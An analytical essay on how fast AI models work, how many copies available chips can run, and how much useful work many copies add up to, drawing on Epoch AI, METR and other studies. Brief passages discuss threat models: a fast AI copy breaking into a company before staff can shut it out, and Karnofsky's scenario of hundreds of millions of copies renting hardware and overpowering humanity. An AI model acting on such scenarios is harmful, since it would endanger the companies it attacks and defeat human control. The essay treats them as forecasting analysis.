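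The highest speeds first came from specialised chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Joyce Er of Cerebras, in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), puts this at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5. A Cerebras chip is a whole wafer of silicon with its memory built in. By Dean's figures, it reads data about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 but holds only half as much, and costs $2 million to $3 million. Fast memory doesn't raise token speed in proportion, because delays between chips remain. Erdil notes that Groq's chips read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 but served models only 2 to 3 times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based provider. Specialised chips also aren't essential, since the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, as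 Harris (2026) describes in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*.

These are all sellers' figures for token speed, mostly stated as "up to", and they don't measure how much sooner a task gets done. Anthropic adds that its speedup applies to the rate of output, not to the wait for the first token, so a copy that reads a lot and writes little will gain less. For the programming job above, a mode 2.5 times as fast would cut the time from 122 minutes to 109 and double the token bill. A mode 8 times as fast would cut the time to 103 minutes and multiply the token bill by six.

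### When more copies can't replace speed

Ten copies can search ten archives in the time one copy takes to search one, but copies can't divide the work this way when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A problem that requires 1,000 such steps of 2,000 tokens each would take one copy over ten hours at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, which is about 54 tokens per second according to the advertised figures. At 750 tokens per second, it would take about 45 minutes. A thousand copies at the standard speed could solve a thousand of these problems overnight, but the first answer would still take over ten hours.

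Extra copies can sometimes make up for a lack of speed by guessing. While one copy works on a step, others can start the next step from each of its likely results, and the system keeps the work that started from the right one, much as speculative decoding does with tokens. But the number of guesses grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible results at each of five steps, covering every path would take 100,000 copies. So speed is hardest to replace in long chains of steps whose results are hard to predict.

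Research is often sequential, because the result of one experiment determines the next. OpenAI describes its researchers launching a batch of experiments overnight and reading the results in the morning, and expects Ultrafast mode to allow several rounds within a working day. This account is promotional and includes no measurements, and the expected speedup is possible only where the model was the bottleneck.

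Speed also matters when someone is trying to stop the copy. Suppose an intruder needs the same two million tokens of dependent work to reach a valuable server, and the company's staff usually find and shut out intruders within two hours. A copy at the standard speed would fail, but one at 750 tokens per second might succeed. A thousand slow copies could each break into a different company, and nearly all could be shut out before reaching a valuable server. Defenders want speed for the same reason. OpenAI's suggested uses include diagnosing a system failure during the outage and spotting suspicious transactions as they happen.

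In a contest against an opponent, speed affects whether a copy succeeds at all, so a system could meet a single-copy definition that ignores time and still lose every real encounter. How fast the copy needs to be depends on the opponent. If an attack takes 45 minutes and defenders need two hours to respond, a faster attack adds only a margin of safety, unless the defenders get faster AI systems too.

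### When the world sets the pace

Generating tokens faster saves little time when most of a task is spent waiting for something the model can't speed up. If a bacterial culture takes 12 hours to grow and planning the next experiment takes an hour, a model that plans in a minute shortens the cycle from 13 hours to about 12. Waiting for clinical trials, deliveries or a manager's signature limits the gain in the same way.

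AI research is limited in this way by the chips that run its experiments. Dean expects experiments to take up 35% of a leading AI company's computing by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024, and running the AI researchers to take about 6%. He sets the second share low because the company would already have plenty of research labour but too little computing for experiments, so more or faster researchers would mostly wait. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess. METR's speedrun agents spent most of their budgets on experiments, which is consistent with his forecast.

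These limits depend partly on how the work is done. A model that waits 50 minutes for a full set of tests could work out which tests matter and run only those, and a biologist's AI system could replace some cultures with simulations. Such planning takes less time when reasoning is faster, so the waiting in a human's working day is only a rough guide to how long an AI system would have to wait. Some waiting will remain, and measuring it requires timing the whole task.

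### What a stated speed has to specify

"50 times human speed" could mean very different things depending on which human activity is used for comparison. A model that generates 45 tokens per second, at about three-quarters of a word per token, writes about 2,000 words a minute, which is 50 times the speed of someone who types 40 words a minute. Dean instead compares AI systems with human thought, which he puts at about ten words per second. By that measure, the same model is less than 3.5 times as fast as a person. Neither figure measures how long the model would take to finish a job.

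The definition should therefore give a task speed and name the task, since one model might be 50 times faster than people at summarising reports and no faster at growing cell cultures. It should count the time spent on tools, experiments and failed attempts. It also has to say which human the model is compared with, because an expert who knows the code may finish in a fraction of the time that a competent newcomer needs. It should account for working hours too, because a person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. A copy running continuously at that person's hourly pace would finish a long project about four times sooner. The AI 2027 milestone that includes a thirty-fold speed needs the same details before anyone can check it.

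Finally, the definition should state a cost, because the same weights run at several speeds and prices. A usable version might read, "One copy fixes at least 80% of the bugs in a given set, each in a tenth of the time an engineer who knows the code would take, for no more than $50 a bug." An evaluator could test that by measuring the time and cost of each fix.

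## How many copies can run at once

The number of copies that a set of chips can run at once is roughly the computing power available divided by the computing power each copy needs. Chips never run a model at their full advertised rate, so the calculation includes a correction:

copies = (peak computing power × utilisation) ÷ computing power per copy

Computing power here means floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. *Utilisation* is the fraction of the peak used to run the model. It is often low because the chips wait for data from memory and for requests from customers.

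A language model performs about two operations per token for each active weight, meaning each weight it uses for that token. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. A model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10^13 FLOP/s. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. That gives it 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s of useful computing power, enough for 200,000 copies, or 20 per chip.

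Suppose the model needs ten times as much inference to do a person's job. If the harness runs ten attempts side by side and keeps the best, each job occupies ten of the 200,000 sessions, and the company can work on only 20,000 jobs at once. If one copy reasons for ten times as long instead, all 200,000 sessions can work on separate jobs, but each finishes a tenth as many per day. Either way, the company gets a tenth as much done. At a thousand times the inference, its 200,000 copies do the work of 200. So when a model first reaches a capability level by using a very large amount of inference, few copies can work at that level at once.

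### Memory limits

Memory can run out before computing power does. The chips have to hold both the weights and the stored data about each copy's earlier text, which sets a second limit:

copies = (total memory − memory for weights) ÷ memory per copy

The number of copies that can run at once is the lower of the two. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of ten has 800. The invented model's weights take up 100 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves 700. If each copy's stored data takes up 36 gigabytes, as in Erdil's example, each group has room for 19 copies, and the company's 1,000 groups can run 19,000 copies instead of 200,000.

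Long texts use up computing power as well, because the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The rack's throughput stops growing at about 870 simultaneous users when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, and at about 130 when each contains 25,000.

Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 test runs on real hardware. The chips achieved about 65% of their peak rate of arithmetic and 30% of their peak rate of reading memory. With those corrections, all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. Epoch AI assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing the total output by that speed gives between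 14 million and 570 million copies of the same model on the same chips.

Recent benchmarks count agents directly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has added a test built from the traffic of coding agents, whose sessions are long and often start bursts of subagents. Its older tests sent single requests of fixed length. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own figures for one agent benchmark, in which a GB300 runs 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 runs 1.4.

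The H100-equivalent compares only rates of arithmetic, so it misses much of this difference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this index, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Assuming that the number of agents grows in line with FLOP/s would therefore have underestimated the increase.

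### Reusing the training computer

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Holden Karnofsky assumes that the training chips switch to running copies. He imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. His two inputs draw on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of such systems:

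- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s.

Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. He concludes that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. He uses the figure to argue that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people.

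The 10^30 FLOP is a total, not a rate, so the division gives copy-years. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the computer that did it can run 317 million copies at once. If training took 100 days, the computer must be faster, and it can run about 1.2 billion.

Both inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the result changes in proportion. Karnofsky's estimate of the computing needed to run a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, while his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of the computing available in 2036. He chose both to suit an early arrival date, and says the central assumptions in Cotra's report would give even more copies. He also implicitly assumes that chips are as efficient at running copies as at training, although they usually spend more time waiting for memory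 when running copies.

Real training runs have been far smaller. The largest in Epoch AI's summary of its research, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the compute per copy that Karnofsky assumes, this would run 160,000 copies for a year, about a two-thousandth of his figure. His estimate is for the computers he expected in the 2030s, although people sometimes quote it as a general fact about trained models.

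### Dividing by a human brain

A quicker method assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. Epoch AI includes this calculation for comparison in an October 2025 estimate of how many workers OpenAI's hardware could replace. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with about 480,000 running models for users and the rest training models or running experiments. Allowing for utilisation of 5% to 30%, it estimates the useful output of the 480,000 at around 10^25 FLOP per day.

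A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Dividing the total daily FLOP by this number gives about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

The method needs no information about any particular model, so it is convenient for systems that don't exist yet, but for existing systems it leaves out the most relevant fact, how much computing they use. The brain figure is also very uncertain. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to run one brain, as in Karnofsky's calculation, the same hardware could run over a million.

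### Comparing tokens

Epoch AI's main estimate counts tokens instead. Its unit is the *human-equivalent worker*, the amount of AI running time needed to do one person's work for a day, on tasks the AI can do.

The calculation starts with how many tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produced in a day. Epoch AI estimates this in two ways. The first is based on hardware: if GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active weights, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second is based on usage. Epoch AI projects that ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day, assumes 4,000 tokens for each, and adds a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion.

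The first figure estimates what the chips could produce and the second what customers asked for, so the first would be much higher for a company with many idle chips.

The next step is to convert tokens into working days, and Epoch AI uses two conversion rates:

- *Thinking speed.* A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At this rate, 19 trillion tokens equal about 80 million workers.
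- *Tokens per task.* On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Eight hours of work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens equal between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

Combining them gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative.

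The second rate seems better where data exist, because it measures finished work. The first measures only words, so a model that repeated itself would appear to be a larger workforce. That rate also depends on a guess about how fast people think, and Dean's figure of ten words per second would reduce the 80 million to about 50 million. But the second rate comes entirely from software work, and other work can need far fewer tokens. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at the first rate, so the first rate would understate its capacity as a translator. Epoch AI combined the two because it didn't want to rely too heavily on either.

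### Why the brain method gives fewer workers

Epoch AI describes the brain-based count as around 500 times smaller than its own, but the two counts, 100,000 and 7 million, differ by a factor of only 70. Some of the conversion rates do give a factor in the hundreds. The table applies each rate to the same 10^25 FLOP per day, assuming that a GPT-5 token takes 300 billion FLOP.

| What counts as one working day | FLOP per working day | Workers | Multiple of the brain count |
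|---|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for eight hours | 2.9 × 10^19 | 350,000 | 1 |
| 8 million tokens (METR tasks, high end) | 2.4 × 10^18 | 4.2 million | 12 |
| 800,000 tokens (METR tasks, low end) | 2.4 × 10^17 | 42 million | 120 |
| 240,000 tokens (thinking speed) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 140 million | 400 |

The brain count is three times the earlier 116,000 because the chips run 24 hours a day, which equals three eight-hour shifts. The token counts are higher than Epoch AI's because the hardware alone would allow about 33 trillion tokens a day rather than 19 trillion.

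The methods differ because they assume very different amounts of computation for a day's work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces the equivalent of about 8 tokens per second. GPT-5 needs about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write at that speed, which is 1/400 of the figure for the brain. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needs more tokens than this rate allows for, which narrows the gap.

The rest of the gap could mean that language models do some kinds of work with much less computing than a brain uses, or that the two methods measure different things. A brain sees, moves a body and keeps learning from experience, whereas the token count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. A future model that could do everything a person does might need far more computing per token, or far more tokens. In that case, the brain-based count may be more accurate for a system like Karnofsky's, even though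 it describes GPT-5 poorly.

### Counting memory

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the method behind Epoch AI's newer estimate, which covers the chips that manufacturers will ship by the end of 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, currently limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI therefore uses projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build, then multiplies that number by how many agents one such chip can run. Each agent is one copy running continuously.

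The summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a result of 33 to 171 million agents at once for frontier models. The number varies widely by model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. A company could run over thirty times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it is less capable.

Converting these agents into workers takes one more step. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. At the low end of the estimate:

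33 million agents × 168 hours = 5.54 billion hours a week

5.54 billion hours ÷ 40 hours = 139 million full-time workers

The high end gives 718 million, and 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro give 8 billion. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

This conversion counts only hours, so an hour of an agent's time equals an hour of a person's even if the agent works much faster or produces something useless. If the agent's speed on the task is known, the result can be multiplied by it. The programming model in the previous section was about five times as fast as the programmer, so a copy of it running all week would do as much of that job as 4.2 × 5 = 21 programmers.

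The adjustment matters most for fast copies. Dean expects a leading AI company at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies on 6% of its computing power, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Counting only the hours they run, these copies equal 4.2 million full-time workers. Multiplying by thinking speed raises the total to 210 million, which is too high for any job where the copies spend time waiting for experiments.

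The memory estimate also counts all the new chips as available for agents, although developers will want many of them for training and delays in building data centres could keep some idle. Prices may also have to fall a long way before customers want that many agents. Li and Bye calculate that using only 20% of the computing to serve paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

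### Whose computers count

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how much hardware is available as well as on the estimation method. The table takes the October 2025 estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, and applies the same rate to larger amounts of hardware.

| Pool of hardware | H100-equivalents | Human-equivalent workers |
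|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips, autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million |
| One data centre (Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site) | 700,000 | 10 million |
| All of OpenAI's chips, autumn 2025 | 1.1 million | 16 million |
| The world's AI chips, January 2026 | 15 million | 220 million |

The narrowest common approach is to count only the copies that could run on the computer that trained the model. Karnofsky does this for his starting figure, as does Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when he predicts "millions of instances" of a future model. The developer certainly has those chips, whereas rival companies will want to keep their own. A government that built such a system might also refuse, for security reasons, to run it on anyone else's hardware.

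But a company selling the work of an AI system that could do any remote job could outbid almost anyone else for chips. It could use the income from each chip it rented to rent more. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and the cloud provider's chips would end up running one system or the other. If a thief published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could also run copies. On this view, the number of copies the training computer could run is the right count only for the first few months, and the world's stock of chips is a better guide after that.

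This objection is convincing for a system that can replace a person in any remote job. It is weaker for a system that does only part of the work, because its owner can't necessarily outbid companies using their chips for something else. Much of the hardware would have to come from other companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's page on economic impact. Moving a model onto another company's chips also takes time, especially if they are a different make.

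Which hardware to count depends on who would run the copies and how quickly. If the concern is what a developer could do in the week after training ends, the count should cover the hardware the developer already controls. For a criminal group with stolen weights, it should cover what the group could rent without attracting attention. A worldwide count suits a slower process in which many companies deploy the same kind of system.

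The world total covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, as listed in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so it leaves out home computers. It also needs a date, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A year-old count is therefore too low by about that factor, even if the models haven't changed.

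Counting the whole world's chips instead of only OpenAI's inference chips multiplies the number of copies by about 31. That is much smaller than the 750-fold range in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. Better data on how many tokens a day's work takes would narrow the estimate more than agreeing on whose chips to include.

### Tasks the AI can't do

All of these counts apply only to tasks the AI can do. This restriction makes little difference to Karnofsky's count, because he assumes a system that can do any remote work. For existing models, it is the most important restriction. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people in 2025, because GPT-5 failed at many tasks no matter how much inference it used.

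Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and an AI system can do 30 of them. AI copies equivalent to seven million human workers supply 280 million hours a week, enough to cover the AI's share of 9.3 million such jobs. People would still have to work the other 93 million hours. Without that human work, the copies would finish none of the jobs, even with twice as many chips.

Newer models can do more, but the restriction still applies. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in *Our latest work*. Other employers might find the models good enough. But the chips that could run tens of millions of frontier agents would not yet give Epoch AI tens of millions of agents that meet its standard.

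Measuring AI in human-equivalent workers can also make it look less useful than it is, because some systems do things that no person could do in any amount of time, and the unit can't measure those. Epoch AI therefore suggests that, once AI can do most human tasks, the count would become a lower bound on its economic effect. That lower bound assumes the copies can work together efficiently, since every method here adds them up.

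## How much work many copies add up to

Adding up copies treats a million of them as a million workers. This is about right for a million separate jobs, such as translating a million unrelated letters, because no copy needs anything from the others. It is usually wrong for one large job. *Effective labour* is what many copies achieve together after losses from coordination, duplicated work and shared errors. If the unit is what one copy achieves alone in the same time, a simple model is

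effective labour = N^λ

where N is the number of copies and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the copies lose nothing, and the smaller λ is, the less each extra copy adds.

| λ | Gain from doubling the copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 16 | 251 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 251 | 63,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A million copies at λ = 0.4, or a thousand at λ = 0.8, do as much work as 251 copies would with no loss of efficiency.

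Economists use the same form for research, in which the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this form to AI, where making a model cheaper to run has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers. The value of λ is disputed. Some forecasters of AI research use 0.5, and 0.4 is near the pessimistic end of the debate. History is a poor guide to λ because the number of researchers rose while new ideas were getting harder to find, and either change could explain slower progress per researcher.

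λ applies to the number of copies and not to their speed. Suppose one company runs 1,000 copies that finish tasks 50 times as fast as normal, and another runs 50,000 copies at normal speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the same total for both. But at λ = 0.4, the effective labour of the fast copies is about 790 and that of the slow ones is 76.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report from Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) objects that in formulas like this one, adding enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell adds a second limit, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating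 it and combining the results. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. If, to use an invented number, today's tools can keep 10,000 copies usefully busy, another 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate the real limit. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, though automation could change that.

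### Where the losses come from

Extra copies save less time when some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law describes this limit, just as it does for faster writing. If a share s of the work has to happen in order, N copies finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one. If a project would take one copy 1,000 hours, including 50 hours of steps that can't be split, a hundred copies would finish it in 59.5 hours, about 17 times as fast. A million copies would finish it in just over 50 hours, about 20 times as fast, so the additional 999,900 copies would save only about 9.5 hours. AI research has many such steps, because some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once without making each run faster.

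Copies that work together also have to keep each other informed. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of how much time this takes. If each line of communication takes a fraction c of the time of each copy it connects, n copies that all talk to each other spend a fraction c(n − 1) of their time communicating. At c = 1%, a group of 101 copies has no time left for other work. If the copies communicate through a reporting hierarchy instead, the average fraction is 2c(n − 1)/n, which at c = 1% stays below 2% however large the group gets, although a manager with too many reports can still hold everyone up.

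Zarov and colleagues then trained a model to work as a small organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, and this growth looked much more like that of the hierarchy. Other groups of agents have coped less well with getting larger. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, but the agents fell behind on each other's requests. Efficiency dropped from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

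Several copies may have the same idea, and discovering the same algorithm a second time is worth almost nothing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel "stepping on toes". Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth trying and each copy picks one at random. A hundred copies would try about 95 different ideas, a thousand would try about 632, and ten thousand would try practically all of them. A coordinator could give each of 1,000 copies a different idea, but any further copies would have nothing new to try. Translating letters is different, because an additional copy can translate another letter.

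Copies of one model are also likely to be wrong about the same things. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 copies would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 60% of the time if they all made the same errors, however many copies voted. Between these extremes, the benefit of more copies depends on the correlation r between the errors of any two copies. Averaging N judgements is as informative as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million copies' judgements is as informative as averaging about ten independent ones.

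That 0.1 is an illustration, and the true figure presumably varies a lot between questions. Copies given different instructions can approach a problem differently, but they all had the same training. Trammell calls their similarity a severe limitation at present, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this to change eventually, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

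Finally, extra copies help little when something else is scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an argument that economists make about computing time for experiments. A standard formula for the pace of research, with equal weight on each input, is

pace = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour and K is computing for experiments, both equal to 1 today. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. At ρ = −0.2, with K fixed, a million times as much labour makes research about 24 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it 32 times as fast, in line with Forethought's figure of about 30. This ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ. It falls to 2 at ρ = −1 and rises to 1,024 at ρ = −0.1.

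The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of work. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the forecasters points out that a company with an enormous amount of labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. The model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When experiments are scarce, better taste makes each one more useful, which extra copies with the same taste can't do.

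### What copies do better than people

Human organisations have all these problems too, and copies avoid some difficulties that people can't. A new employee may need months to become useful, whereas a new copy can start with the same notes, code and experiment logs as the existing ones. A company with spare chips can therefore double its workforce without hiring or training anybody. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively. He adds that copies presumably won't leave to start a rival company.

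Sharing knowledge can also save work. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one agent searched for answers and pooled what they found. As the group grew from one to eight, each copy made fewer searches because it could use the others' partial results. The quality of each copy's work also improved, up to a group size of about five.

Copies can work around the clock, which gives each one 4.2 times the weekly hours of a full-time employee. The extra hours multiply each copy's output, so λ doesn't reduce this gain. At λ = 0.4, a million copies would do about 1,050 times as much in a week as one employee, if an hour of a copy's work is worth the same as an hour of the employee's. Easier sharing among copies could be more valuable than the extra hours, because it might raise λ itself. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase the effective labour of a million copies from 251 to 1,000.

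### A million mediocre copies against one expert

Suppose a company can have either a million copies of a mediocre model or one expert. The copies are better for answering routine tax questions from a million customers. If the company instead has one hard problem to solve, the choice depends mainly on whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

If checking is easy, the company can let every copy try and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a standard approximation for this. When scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts scores about μ + σ√(2 ln N). The gain over the mean grows very slowly with N. Its exact value is about 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand attempts and 4.9 for a million. If the copies average 50 points with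 a standard deviation of 8, the best of a thousand scores about 76 and the best of a million about 89. The best of a million would therefore beat an expert who scores 80 but not one who scores 95.

If nobody can check the answers, the company can't tell which of the million scores 89. Picking one at random gives 50 points on average, and a vote doesn't remove the errors that the copies share. Much expert work has this problem. For example, only an expert could reliably pick the best of a million research proposals. Extra attempts also don't help when only the first one counts, as in surgery.

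Wang and colleagues ran something close to this contest on a small scale. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a small and cheap model, 12 tasks that a program could score, such as writing fast code for chips, formalising a proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. The copies worked in teams of ten that shared notes on a forum, and only the best team's result counted. At equal cost, these teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a much stronger model, on four of the eight tasks where the comparison was possible. On the formal proof, the best of eight teams scored 52.0 out of 100, while the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, which cost the same in total, averaged 47.9.

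### Results from teams of agents

In the same experiments, the arrangement of the copies also affected scores. Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 copies working alone. They also scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. The single team got worse on all four tasks as it grew from 64 copies to 100, which N^λ can't represent for any positive λ. Agents tended to copy a teammate's best solution, which helps a small team but makes a large one converge on a single approach. The evidence on big teams is limited because each size had only one to five runs and the forum index listed only the newest and unread posts.

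Zarov and colleagues measured an exponent directly. As their organisation grew from one specialist to eight, the lines of code it wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where many approaches can work, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer. N leaves out the chief executive, who also does some of the work, so output proportional to the size of the whole organisation would give an exponent of about 0.73. The loss on open-ended tasks may therefore have been small. Extending the two curves to a million copies gives effective labour of 9,100 on open-ended tasks and 72 on the others, but the data stop at eight specialists, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

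Some of the benefit was speed, since a single copy using as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's improvement in scores but took about three times as long. Training mattered too, because the same setup lowered two other models' scores, each on 12 of 16 benchmarks. λ therefore depends on the model, the harness and the task, and developers are working to raise it.

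OpenAI has used far larger groups. In September 2026, one of its internal models solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem, that the work cost "millions of dollars", and that OpenAI announced the proof a week after starting. Ten thousand copies can evidently work on one hard problem, at least when the result is a proof that others can check. We can't tell from one success how far a hundred copies of the same model would have got.

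### More code than finished work

In most companies AI agents still work alongside people, and their combined output has grown much less than the AI's share of the activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median in April was about $50, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart.

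OpenAI's researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures and gives no figure for overall progress. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed a human to intervene at least once. So the 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, and the number of extra researchers whose work they matched could be much lower.

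He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The company roughly reached its target in ten months, going from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. The study's main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is mildly reassuring about quality. The study doesn't measure how much more software reached customers.

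Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
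| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

More new apps also appeared in app marketplaces, but total use of new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that human work. At an elasticity of 1 or above, enough AI output could make up for any shortage of human work, but below 1 the amount of human work limits total output. Forethought's example for experiments, with ρ = −0.2, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83, so the human bottleneck in software appears to be much tighter.

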